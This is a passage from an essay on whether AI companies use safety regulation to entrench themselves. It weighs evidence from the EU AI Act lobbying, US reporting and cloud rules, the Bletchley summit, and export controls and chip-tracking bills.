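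The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, and four of that paper's authors replied within days. Two of them, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, had led Google's AI ethics team until they lost their jobs after a dispute that began with the paper. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, named three harms the letter had not addressed: the exploitation of workers and taking of data to build commercial products, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power among a few people. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine seem responsible, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

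They wanted companies to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and to take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists and migrants facing automated border controls, to have a say. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, so the disagreement was mainly about which dangers deserved the public's attention.

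Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities and narrative benefit the institute's supporters. Elon Musk signed the letter, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute. Mitchell herself worked for Hugging Face, which hosts open models and might have lost business under strict rules on releasing them.

The proposed pause is a poor example of incumbents protecting themselves. Fortune (2023) lists the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the early signatories. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic, according to Newser's *Open Letter Demands AI Labs Pause Sophisticated Work* (2023). The blog post *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* points out that GPT-4 was thought to be the most powerful model of its day, so a pause would mainly have held back OpenAI and given others time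 to catch up. Musk was setting up a competitor, xAI, that spring. A selfish motive would be more plausible among the challengers, and in any case no laboratory paused.

The extinction statement looked more suspicious because the incumbents did sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), issued on 30 May, contains the one-sentence statement, which calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people signed. They included Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, but no leader of Meta. Whittaker retorted in a *Guardian* interview that these people could pause AI if they wanted to.

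Her point suggests that the executives were inconsistent, although each could answer that stopping alone would only let a rival take the lead. It applies less to the academics who signed, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did not run frontier companies. The statement also proposed no policy, so it could not by itself create a barrier to entry or weaken a rule. It could still influence which harms governments addressed first, and the ethics scholars could soon cite one government as an example.

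### Britain's summit

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. Two weeks later he and President Biden agreed to work together on AI safety. Gary Marcus responded the same day with an essay, *Two Models of AI Oversight*. He said a post by Rachel Coldicutt, a British technology expert, captured his fear that governments would make rules "that entrench the incumbents, whilst doing too little for humanity".

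That definition combines the investors' charge with the ethics scholars', as Marcus's warning to the Senate about "greenwashing" had done. Marcus thought that photographs of ministers with technology executives sent the wrong message when no independent scientists, ethicists or civil society groups were in the room. He again wanted government approval for AI deployed at large scale, along with outside audits and strong liability laws. He offered government approval as a remedy for capture, but Andreessen would have called it capture because it is a centralizing measure.

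Sunak's AI Safety Summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent him a letter of protest two days earlier. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. The signatories called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wrote that it had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists Amnesty International, the AI Now Institute and Mozilla among them. Mozilla had its own interest in open-source software.

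A few critics did attend the UK summit. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told ministers and company executives that they risked further entrenching "a handful of private actors". In a joint statement, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, civil society participants argued that the evidence of harm already justified mandatory transparency and testing. They also argued that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on AI would concentrate power further.

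The agenda partly supports the complaint. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records that the first day's discussions began with the misuse of frontier models, then turned to unpredictable leaps in ability and loss of control, but one roundtable covered elections, bias and inequality. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the summit had made global progress on AI safety. He conceded that the declaration signed by 28 governments, and a separate agreement between some of them and American technology companies, contained little detail.

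Neither document bound companies to anything, as someone alleging weak-rule capture would predict. But the British government had already decided against new AI legislation in a March 2023 policy paper, two months before Sunak met the chief executives. Talk of extinction may have given ministers something impressive to do instead of legislating, but it did not displace a planned bill. Alongside the summit, the government also set up a public body, the AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models. Yew and Judge cite reporting that the institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them, giving security and intellectual property as its reasons. This limits how far the public can check either the companies or the institute.

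### What companies asked for in Brussels

The EU AI Act is a better test of the regulatory-capture charge, because it became law and part of the lobbying is on record. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others largely unregulated. General-purpose models fit this scheme badly, since the same model can screen job applicants or write poems. By 2022 legislators were considering whether to treat such models as high-risk regardless of how they were used.

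OpenAI argued against classifying general-purpose AI systems as high-risk by default under the EU AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on European Commission records obtained through freedom of information requests. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told officials they were worried about general-purpose systems falling into the high-risk category by default. In September, the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI recommended scrapping an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their text or images for human work. It also asked for exemptions for minor tasks in employment and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and for freedom to make safety updates without waiting for a long official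 assessment.

The European Parliament adopted its negotiating text in June 2023 without the amendment and without wording from earlier drafts that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign network European Digital Rights told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety measures but opposed proposals to make them a legal minimum. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that policymakers had asked for the company's views and that the Act had evolved substantially since.

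The documents are weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the headline suggests. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, and before ChatGPT existed. Altman did keep up the pressure afterwards. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, then withdrew the threat. But his positions were compatible, because he asked Washington to require licences for powerful future models, while his company asked Brussels for lighter duties on the products it was already selling. To the ethics scholars, this combination is more damaging than inconsistency, since they had accused the industry of wanting strict rules for future systems and mild ones for current systems.

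Google and Microsoft had lobbied along the same lines, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use and not on the often larger companies that build the general-purpose model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives a public-interest reason to resist what the three companies wanted, though its results come from a theoretical model and not from data on European companies. It models a developer that builds a general-purpose system, specialists who adapt it, and a regulator that sets minimum safety standards for one or both. In the model, weak standards for the specialists alone can leave the final product less safe than no regulation would. One possible explanation is that the developer can do less safety work if it expects the law to make its customers do more. Suitable standards for both can improve safety and performance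 together.

The hardest lobbying in the last months of negotiations over the Act came from Mistral, a French start-up competing with the established AI companies, with help from Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. Two experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* independently cited O as a former official known for criticising the technology industry who then lobbied for a provision to exempt Mistral. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for models like Mistral's with codes of conduct. Mistral argued for special treatment partly on the grounds that Europe needed a rival to the American companies. In February 2024, less than three months after negotiators settled the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft.

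The final Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, gave each lobby part of what it wanted.

| Request | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022: do not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | A separate category for these models, with its own binding duties |
| OpenAI, 2022: drop high-risk status for output that people could mistake for human work | No such status, but duties to disclose chatbots and label synthetic media |
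| OpenAI, 2022: exempt minor tasks in employment and education | An exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions, unless they profile people |
| Google, 2021: leave open-source software out of scope | A partial exemption, which does not cover banned or high-risk uses or systems with disclosure duties |
| Mistral, 2023: an exemption from the rules | Lighter documentation duties for open models, unless they pose "systemic risk" |

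The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also write technical documentation, which goes to regulators and not to the public. These are the kind of rules Gebru and colleagues wanted, though they had asked for fuller disclosure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of such models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold ten times higher, exempting models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations from regulation.

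When negotiators agreed on the threshold, it was far above anything Mistral had released, so the heaviest duties fell on the incumbents, while Mistral, the start-up that lobbied hardest against binding rules, got much lighter ones. This is nearly the reverse of entry-barrier capture. Whether it counts as weak-rule capture depends on the starting point. Companies won a good deal compared with the 2022 proposals to treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but lost compared with the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no duties for these models. A critic would have to defend one of those versions as the public interest, and then separate OpenAI's influence from that of Google, Microsoft and the French government, which were all pushing the same way.

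The two camps can read the AI Act's open-source exemption very differently. Yew and Judge present it as a success for Google, which had told the Commission that open-source software was critical to AI innovation. They add that a vague definition of "open source" lets a company such as Meta claim the lighter treatment without the openness the term once implied. An investor in start-ups would see the exemption as a defence against capture through barriers to entry. Both could be right about who benefits, and the Act's drafters tried to limit the drawbacks by withdrawing the exemption for dangerous uses and for the largest models.

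### What insiders report

Much lobbying leaves no documents to request, which is the main reason to interview people who watch it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Kevin Wei and three colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans. Two interviewees had worked in Congress, and the rest came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked interviewees what good AI regulation would achieve and what the companies wanted, then showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

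Most interviewees feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought that building regulatory barriers was not yet a goal for AI companies, because they still had to make their products profitable. Another said that worrying about such barriers made no sense when a training run might cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer, however, described something close to raising rivals' costs, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that competitors must match them.

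Interviewees cited agenda-setting as a method in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. Information management usually meant withholding facts about models or training data. Academic capture here means the dependence Whittaker had described, in which university researchers need the companies' money and computing power and drift towards questions useful to the companies.

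The examples behind the figure of 15 support the ethics scholars less strongly than the figure itself seems to. Interviewees said companies warned that regulation would mean losing a race with China, offered their own safety policies as the model for law, and steered discussion towards engineering details that outsiders could not contest. One AI ethics researcher objected that the focus on generated text and images meant ignoring police, military and surveillance uses. Extinction hardly features in the published examples. They show companies trying to control the agenda, mostly by arguing against regulation, but give little evidence about whether safety advocates were helping them.

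Interviews like these can reveal methods that no public register records, and they are good evidence of what informed people worry about, but they cannot show how often a method is used or whether it changed a law. The figure of 15 is the number of interviews in which a subject came up as important, and the researchers had shown interviewees a list. The sample was partly a convenience sample, and leaving out company employees removed one source of bias but meant that the researchers heard no defence from them. Most interviewees did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against that conclusion.

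They also cite firmer figures from other researchers, who found that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and that AI companies and their associations accounted for 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered that year. These figures show that industry had access to policymakers, which is necessary for capture but far from proof of it.

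### Evidence as a form of influence

Companies can also influence regulators through research. Yew and Judge describe a loop in which companies present their safety tests as rigorous enough for voluntary commitments but too immature for binding rules. Governments and universities then work to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more respectable. OpenAI called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" in a 2023 submission to the US government, and Anthropic made a similar argument to California a year later. When Anthropic announced its own safety policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of its Claude models.

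Their most telling example concerns officials more than companies. Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its answers using a written list of principles. The European Parliament's archive unit wrote that this "ensures" the system follows its rules. Training can make a behaviour more likely but can't guarantee it, so the unit mistook a training technique for a form of legal compliance.

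Yew and Judge describe a second, anti-regulatory function that safety techniques can have, without arguing that the techniques fail or that companies adopt them in bad faith. This makes their account fair-minded but hard to refute, because publishing a model, testing it and training it to behave could each count as anti-regulatory. A company may also be right when it says the science is too immature to support a detailed rule. A more useful check is whether that company will accept a simpler rule in the meantime, such as a duty to publish its test results.

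If companies were using expertise to overwhelm regulators, the technical material they submit should show signs of it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 AI-related requests from American federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the evidence each comment cited and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length. Universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

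Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of capture through information, and that companies' sparse citations are at odds with their calls for "evidence-based" policy. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests a division of labour. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Of their own research articles that they cited, 64% were preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

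The count measures what commenters supplied, not what regulators believed, and a company with direct access to a minister may not need to cite sources. So the result rules out one route to capture but provides little information about the private meetings that Wei and colleagues heard about.

### Whether extreme risks crowd out present harms

The ethics scholars' charge depends on attention being so limited that concern about extinction displaces concern about other problems. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* supported them, telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replies to that editorial, arguing that a large enough catastrophe deserves attention even when the evidence for it is modest. When Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, released the extinction statement, he said governments and companies should also deal with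 immediate harms such as misinformation. They could in principle do both, though parliaments have limited time and research funders have limited money.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, headlines about AI's present harms or benefits, or no headlines. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. Participants rated these harms as more likely than catastrophe throughout.

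In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such drop. Together, the experiments are decent evidence that reading about catastrophe once does not distract ordinary readers from present harms. The ethics scholars were more concerned with the effects on ministers, funders and newspaper editors over several years, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not settle that question.

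*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines three premises of the distraction argument: that legislators turned to future systems, that extinction warnings were the cause, and that present harms lost attention as a result. It concludes that the argument is largely unsupported, since attention to immediate concerns had not fallen and in some cases had grown. That attention might still have grown faster without the competition. The AI Act, however, is an example of legislators addressing both. They added duties for the most powerful models during the two years when extinction warnings were loudest, and kept the bans and the rules on hiring, education and policing in the same law.

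Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the technical documents of seven American and Chinese model families from 2022 to 2025 for mentions of particular harms. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the start, and factual accuracy was also widely covered. Cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats became more prominent only in the last two years. The companies said very little about addiction to chatbots or the loss of skills through relying on them. About ten of the 18,000 papers at leading AI conferences in 2025 dealt with harms to cognition and mental health.

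Chalkidis and Søgaard's keyword search counted mentions, not effort, and did not track loss of control, so it cannot show how much attention that risk took. Still, discrimination, the harm that Gebru and colleagues were best known for studying, was near the top of the companies' lists. Chalkidis and Søgaard's suggested reasons for the gap include that these harms are difficult to measure, that academics follow the industry's lead, and that companies have no evident financial reason to encourage people to use their products less. The last reason would apply even if nobody had ever warned about extinction.

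## Reporting training runs, checking cloud customers and tracking chips

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order that required some AI companies to report part of what they were doing to the government. Gebru and colleagues had wanted companies to disclose it to the public. The reporting duty is about as close to pure monitoring as AI policy has come, because it required no licence and gave no official the power to stop a model. If the charge of entry-barrier capture applies even to this duty, it applies to almost any rule.

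### What companies had to report

The duty applied to anyone developing a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health, and to anyone who owned a very large computing cluster. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department sent developers a first mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register, under the title *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

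Under the proposal, a company would email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have to explain how it protected the training run from interference, who held the model's weights and how they guarded them, and what its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, had found. The department was particularly interested in whether a model could help amateurs make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The proposal set no pass mark, and the bureau would keep the answers confidential.

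These thresholds were high. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a covered cluster needed about 100,000 of them, which would have cost billions of dollars. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, each company would spend about $67,000. Anderljung and colleagues had estimated that the compute for a run of that size would cost $100 million or more, so the paperwork would add less than 0.1 per cent. The rule therefore deters practically no developer who can afford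 the run.

The department made the estimate itself, and regulators have a reason to understate the burden of their forms. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, reporting would still cost less than 1% as much as the training run. Commerce expected more companies to exceed the thresholds as the technology advanced, and said it would revise them, which might limit how many companies had to report.

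Biological models are the only part of the reporting scheme where the usual complaint about the burden on small developers has some numerical support. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code, Biden's order set a threshold of only 10^23 operations. At the same price per operation, that much compute costs about $100,000, which a start-up or a university laboratory can afford, and $67,000 of paperwork would add substantially to that cost. Commerce left these models to a separate survey, so nobody knows what the burden would have been.

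### What the letter to Biden objected to

Within days of the order, a16z published a letter to Biden signed by Marc Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz, Yann LeCun, the games programmer John Carmack and others. *Open Source AI* (McNamara, 2023), by a software engineer who supported the letter, described it as a warning about potential restrictions on open-source AI. The signatories also thought that the order defined the covered models too broadly and would subject small companies to requirements suited to large ones. So they objected to the definition and to possible later restrictions on open models, and much less to having companies report giant training runs to the government.

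Their complaint about the definition was understandable but mostly mistaken about who would have to report. The definition mentioned models with "at least tens of billions of parameters" that were dangerous or that someone could easily modify to be dangerous. Llama 2, the open-weight model that Meta had released that July, had 70 billion parameters in its largest version. The duty to report depended on compute, however, and a standard estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. Meta used about 2 trillion tokens, so the sum is

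6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) ≈ 8 × 10^23,

which is less than a hundredth of the threshold. The signatories were on firmer ground about the future, since the order let Commerce change the technical conditions.

The letter also claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, that nobody can fully see how a model reaches its conclusions. Carmack and another signatory, the a16z partner Martin Casado, later conceded that the claim was false. That doesn't affect the argument about definitions, but it suggests that the signatories had not read the letter very closely. A month after the letter, Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told a Senate forum that predictions of doom, made with little or no data, could lead to misguided regulation.

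In an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), Horowitz called parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open-source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture." The order called for an inquiry into open models but did not restrict them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, opened the inquiry in February 2024.

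Several groups were suspicious of the inquiry. The Abundance Institute (2024), which promotes new technology, read the NTIA's questions as a plan to divide a continuous range of models into "open" and "closed" categories so that officials could rate the risk of each. The concern extended well beyond investors. R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* is a coalition letter defending open models whose contacts were at Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group.

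NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* acknowledged that bad actors could misuse open models, but found too little evidence that such models added enough risk to justify restricting them. It recommended collecting more evidence while preserving the option to restrict certain future models. This result should have reassured those who suspected Biden's officials of setting up the inquiry to help incumbents at the expense of open-source developers.

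a16z had a better argument about who was advising the government. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a board on AI safety whose members included Altman, Amodei and the heads of Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. In an op-ed for The Wall Street Journal, the firm complained that the AI companies on the board were either among the world's largest or had taken significant money from those that were, and that all of them publicly favoured stronger regulation. That is a reasonable charge of agenda capture. The board's task was to advise on AI in infrastructure such as power grids, though, and it did not run the reporting scheme.

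### Andreessen's meetings and the end of the order

In late 2024 Marc Andreessen made a much more serious allegation. He told Joe Rogan, in an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, that officials had described a future in which the government completely controlled a small number of large AI companies, and had told him "don't even start startups". The meetings took place in May 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), and Andreessen gave them as a key reason for endorsing Donald Trump.

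TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen's description of AI meetings with Biden administration* reports that Altman said he had been in rooms with officials and other companies but had never heard such a plan. Both men had a stake in the dispute. Andreessen was explaining his choice of candidate, and Altman ran the company most likely to be among the few chosen.

The administration's published documents fit Altman's version better. Within about two months of the meetings, the NTIA advised against restricting open weights, and in September Commerce proposed a rule that consisted of emails and questionnaires. Officials sometimes say things in private that they would never publish, and one may well have speculated about a future with only a few AI companies, but such a remark would not be a policy. Notes from the meetings, or another investor's independent recollection, would make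 the allegation much stronger.

Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* calls Andreessen and Horowitz's description of Biden's policy misleading. It quotes them saying they discussed Trump's AI plans with him over dinner, including a pledge to repeal the "dangerous" executive order. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and Commerce never completed its rule.

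Investors at a16z had access to the candidate and got the repeal they wanted, but that does not establish weak-rule capture. They described confirming a pledge that was already in the party's platform, which is not evidence that they had obtained it. The same standard has to apply to them as to OpenAI.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

A company that cannot buy an advanced chip can often rent one. In January 2024 the Commerce Department therefore proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities, much as banks do. Providers would collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses, and would make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have to notify the department if they learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

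The proposal had less to do with fears about advanced AI than its timing suggests. In January 2021, in the last days of his first term, Trump had ordered Commerce to write rules for similar identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Biden's order added the duty to report on AI training.

Trade groups for cloud and internet companies objected that the checks would be costly and intrusive, that criminals would evade them with false identities, and that honest foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. These objections were partly commercial, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn a great deal from foreign customers. They also count against the idea that the largest technology companies designed the measure to protect themselves.

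Small cloud providers had more reason to worry than large ones. The proposal had no general exemption by size, so a small hosting company would have needed a customer identification programme just as Amazon would, and the cost of setting one up is largely fixed. The cloud checks were therefore more likely than the reporting rule to entrench incumbents, though these were cloud providers, not AI laboratories. Exempting companies without AI chips would have solved most of this problem for checks on AI training, but not for checks on hackers, the original target, because hackers also rent ordinary servers.

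The proposal would also have let the Commerce Department restrict access to compute as well as monitor its use. The department could have barred providers from serving particular foreign customers or customers in particular countries, or set conditions on the service. It had not completed the rule when Biden left office.

### Denying chips and tracking them

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, mainly for military reasons. Export controls have a centralizing effect because they limit who can get the chips to develop advanced AI, though by country and not by company. Location checks only let officials see where a chip has gone. People often argue about the two policies together, partly because Congress has been considering them together.

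| Bill | What it would do | Kind of measure | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over China for advanced chips | Rations chips | Passed the Senate in October 2025, then dropped from that year's defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | Stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and target Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad | Denies chips | Agreed for the new defence bill |
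| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines | Denies the means to make chips | Agreed for the new defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Tracks chips | Agreed for the new defence bill |

Without an export ban, there would be no smuggled chips to look for, so anyone who rejects the ban has little use for tracking. But reliable tracking could allow a looser ban, because officials could approve a sale to Malaysia with more confidence that the chips would stay there.

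Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable ways to check where chips are. Inspectors could visit the customer and count the chips, an American company in control of the chips could certify that none were missing, or the chips could respond to a signal in a way that showed their rough location.

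The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures the time this takes. If the round trip takes t seconds and light travels c kilometres a second, the chip can be no further away than

c × t / 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go there and back. That range includes Malaysia but no part of mainland China. The chip is probably closer, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that a chip is where it should be, while a slow one may mean only that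 the network is busy. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key. A smuggled chip that never connects to the internet will not reply at all, but a missing reply is a reason to send an inspector.

The method works on existing hardware. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that developers have demonstrated it on H100s. But in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says however that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This rests on Foster's word, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond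 to requests for comment. The company has since partly confirmed that it can track chips by deploying its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

Nvidia's public slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. If so, Nvidia was objecting to something the bill does not require, although a later Congress could change the wording.

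This bill also has supporters with a commercial interest in it. A group of companies that track shipments of sensitive technology endorsed it in June 2026, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026). They may sell more tracking if it passes, a benefit no AI laboratory would get.

The bill may also be too weak. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" inspections, and that a smuggler with advance notice can move the evidence. That version also gives Commerce up to a year to require any mechanism at all, longer than the original bill did. Rehman assumes that industry pressure caused the delay, which is plausible but would need to be confirmed by drafts or correspondence.

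### Nvidia against Anthropic

Nvidia and Anthropic have argued about export controls since early 2025, and each has taken the position that suits its business. Nvidia sells most of the world's advanced AI chips and loses sales when governments restrict exports. Anthropic's models compete with Chinese ones, so it gains when Chinese developers run short of chips.

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule" to control the export of AI chips to most of the world. In April 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep and tighten the rule's main features, and mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and told American companies to concentrate on innovation. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May.

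In June Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. According to Huang, Amodei thinks AI is so frightening and so expensive that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei later called this an "outrageous lie" and said he had never claimed it. Anthropic pointed to its support for transparency rules that would apply to itself.

Huang's remark makes the charge of entry-barrier capture, but it describes the export controls badly. They leave OpenAI, Google, Meta and every American start-up free to compete with Anthropic, which is not what a company trying to be the only developer would want. A narrower version of the charge still holds, because Chinese companies release cheap open-weight models that hold down Anthropic's prices, and a chip shortage makes it harder for them to improve those models. Anthropic would benefit from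 the shortage whether or not its security argument is correct.

Jon Decker, who runs a free-market campaign group, accused Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) of trying to "pull the ladder up" by supporting liability and disclosure laws and bans on "competitors exporting the physical chips". But the main exporter is Nvidia, which supplies Anthropic and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. An export ban takes customers away from Nvidia and doesn't stop an American newcomer from training a model. If anything, it leaves more chips for newcomers to buy.

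That was the stated purpose of the GAIN AI Act. Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that sales to China could hurt American companies that needed the same chips. Microsoft supported the bill publicly, and Amazon did so in private talks with Senate staff, according to press reports that November. Both buy enormous quantities of chips, so in this case large incumbents did want a rule that would help them get a scarce input. But start-ups would have had the same priority over Chinese buyers, and the companies the bill shut out were abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reports that critics in the industry told senators the bill would restrict competition.

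Nvidia's campaign against the bill is better evidence of industry influence than anything in the dispute over reporting. After the Senate passed the measure, Huang met Trump and argued against it, and lawmakers dropped it from the defence bill, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Nvidia CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised him for lobbying behind closed doors. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's lead sponsor, has since said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, intent and action are fairly clear. The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge, because the White House also opposed the bill. The public interest is harder still to judge, because people who agree about the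 danger from China disagree about whether selling it chips increases that danger.

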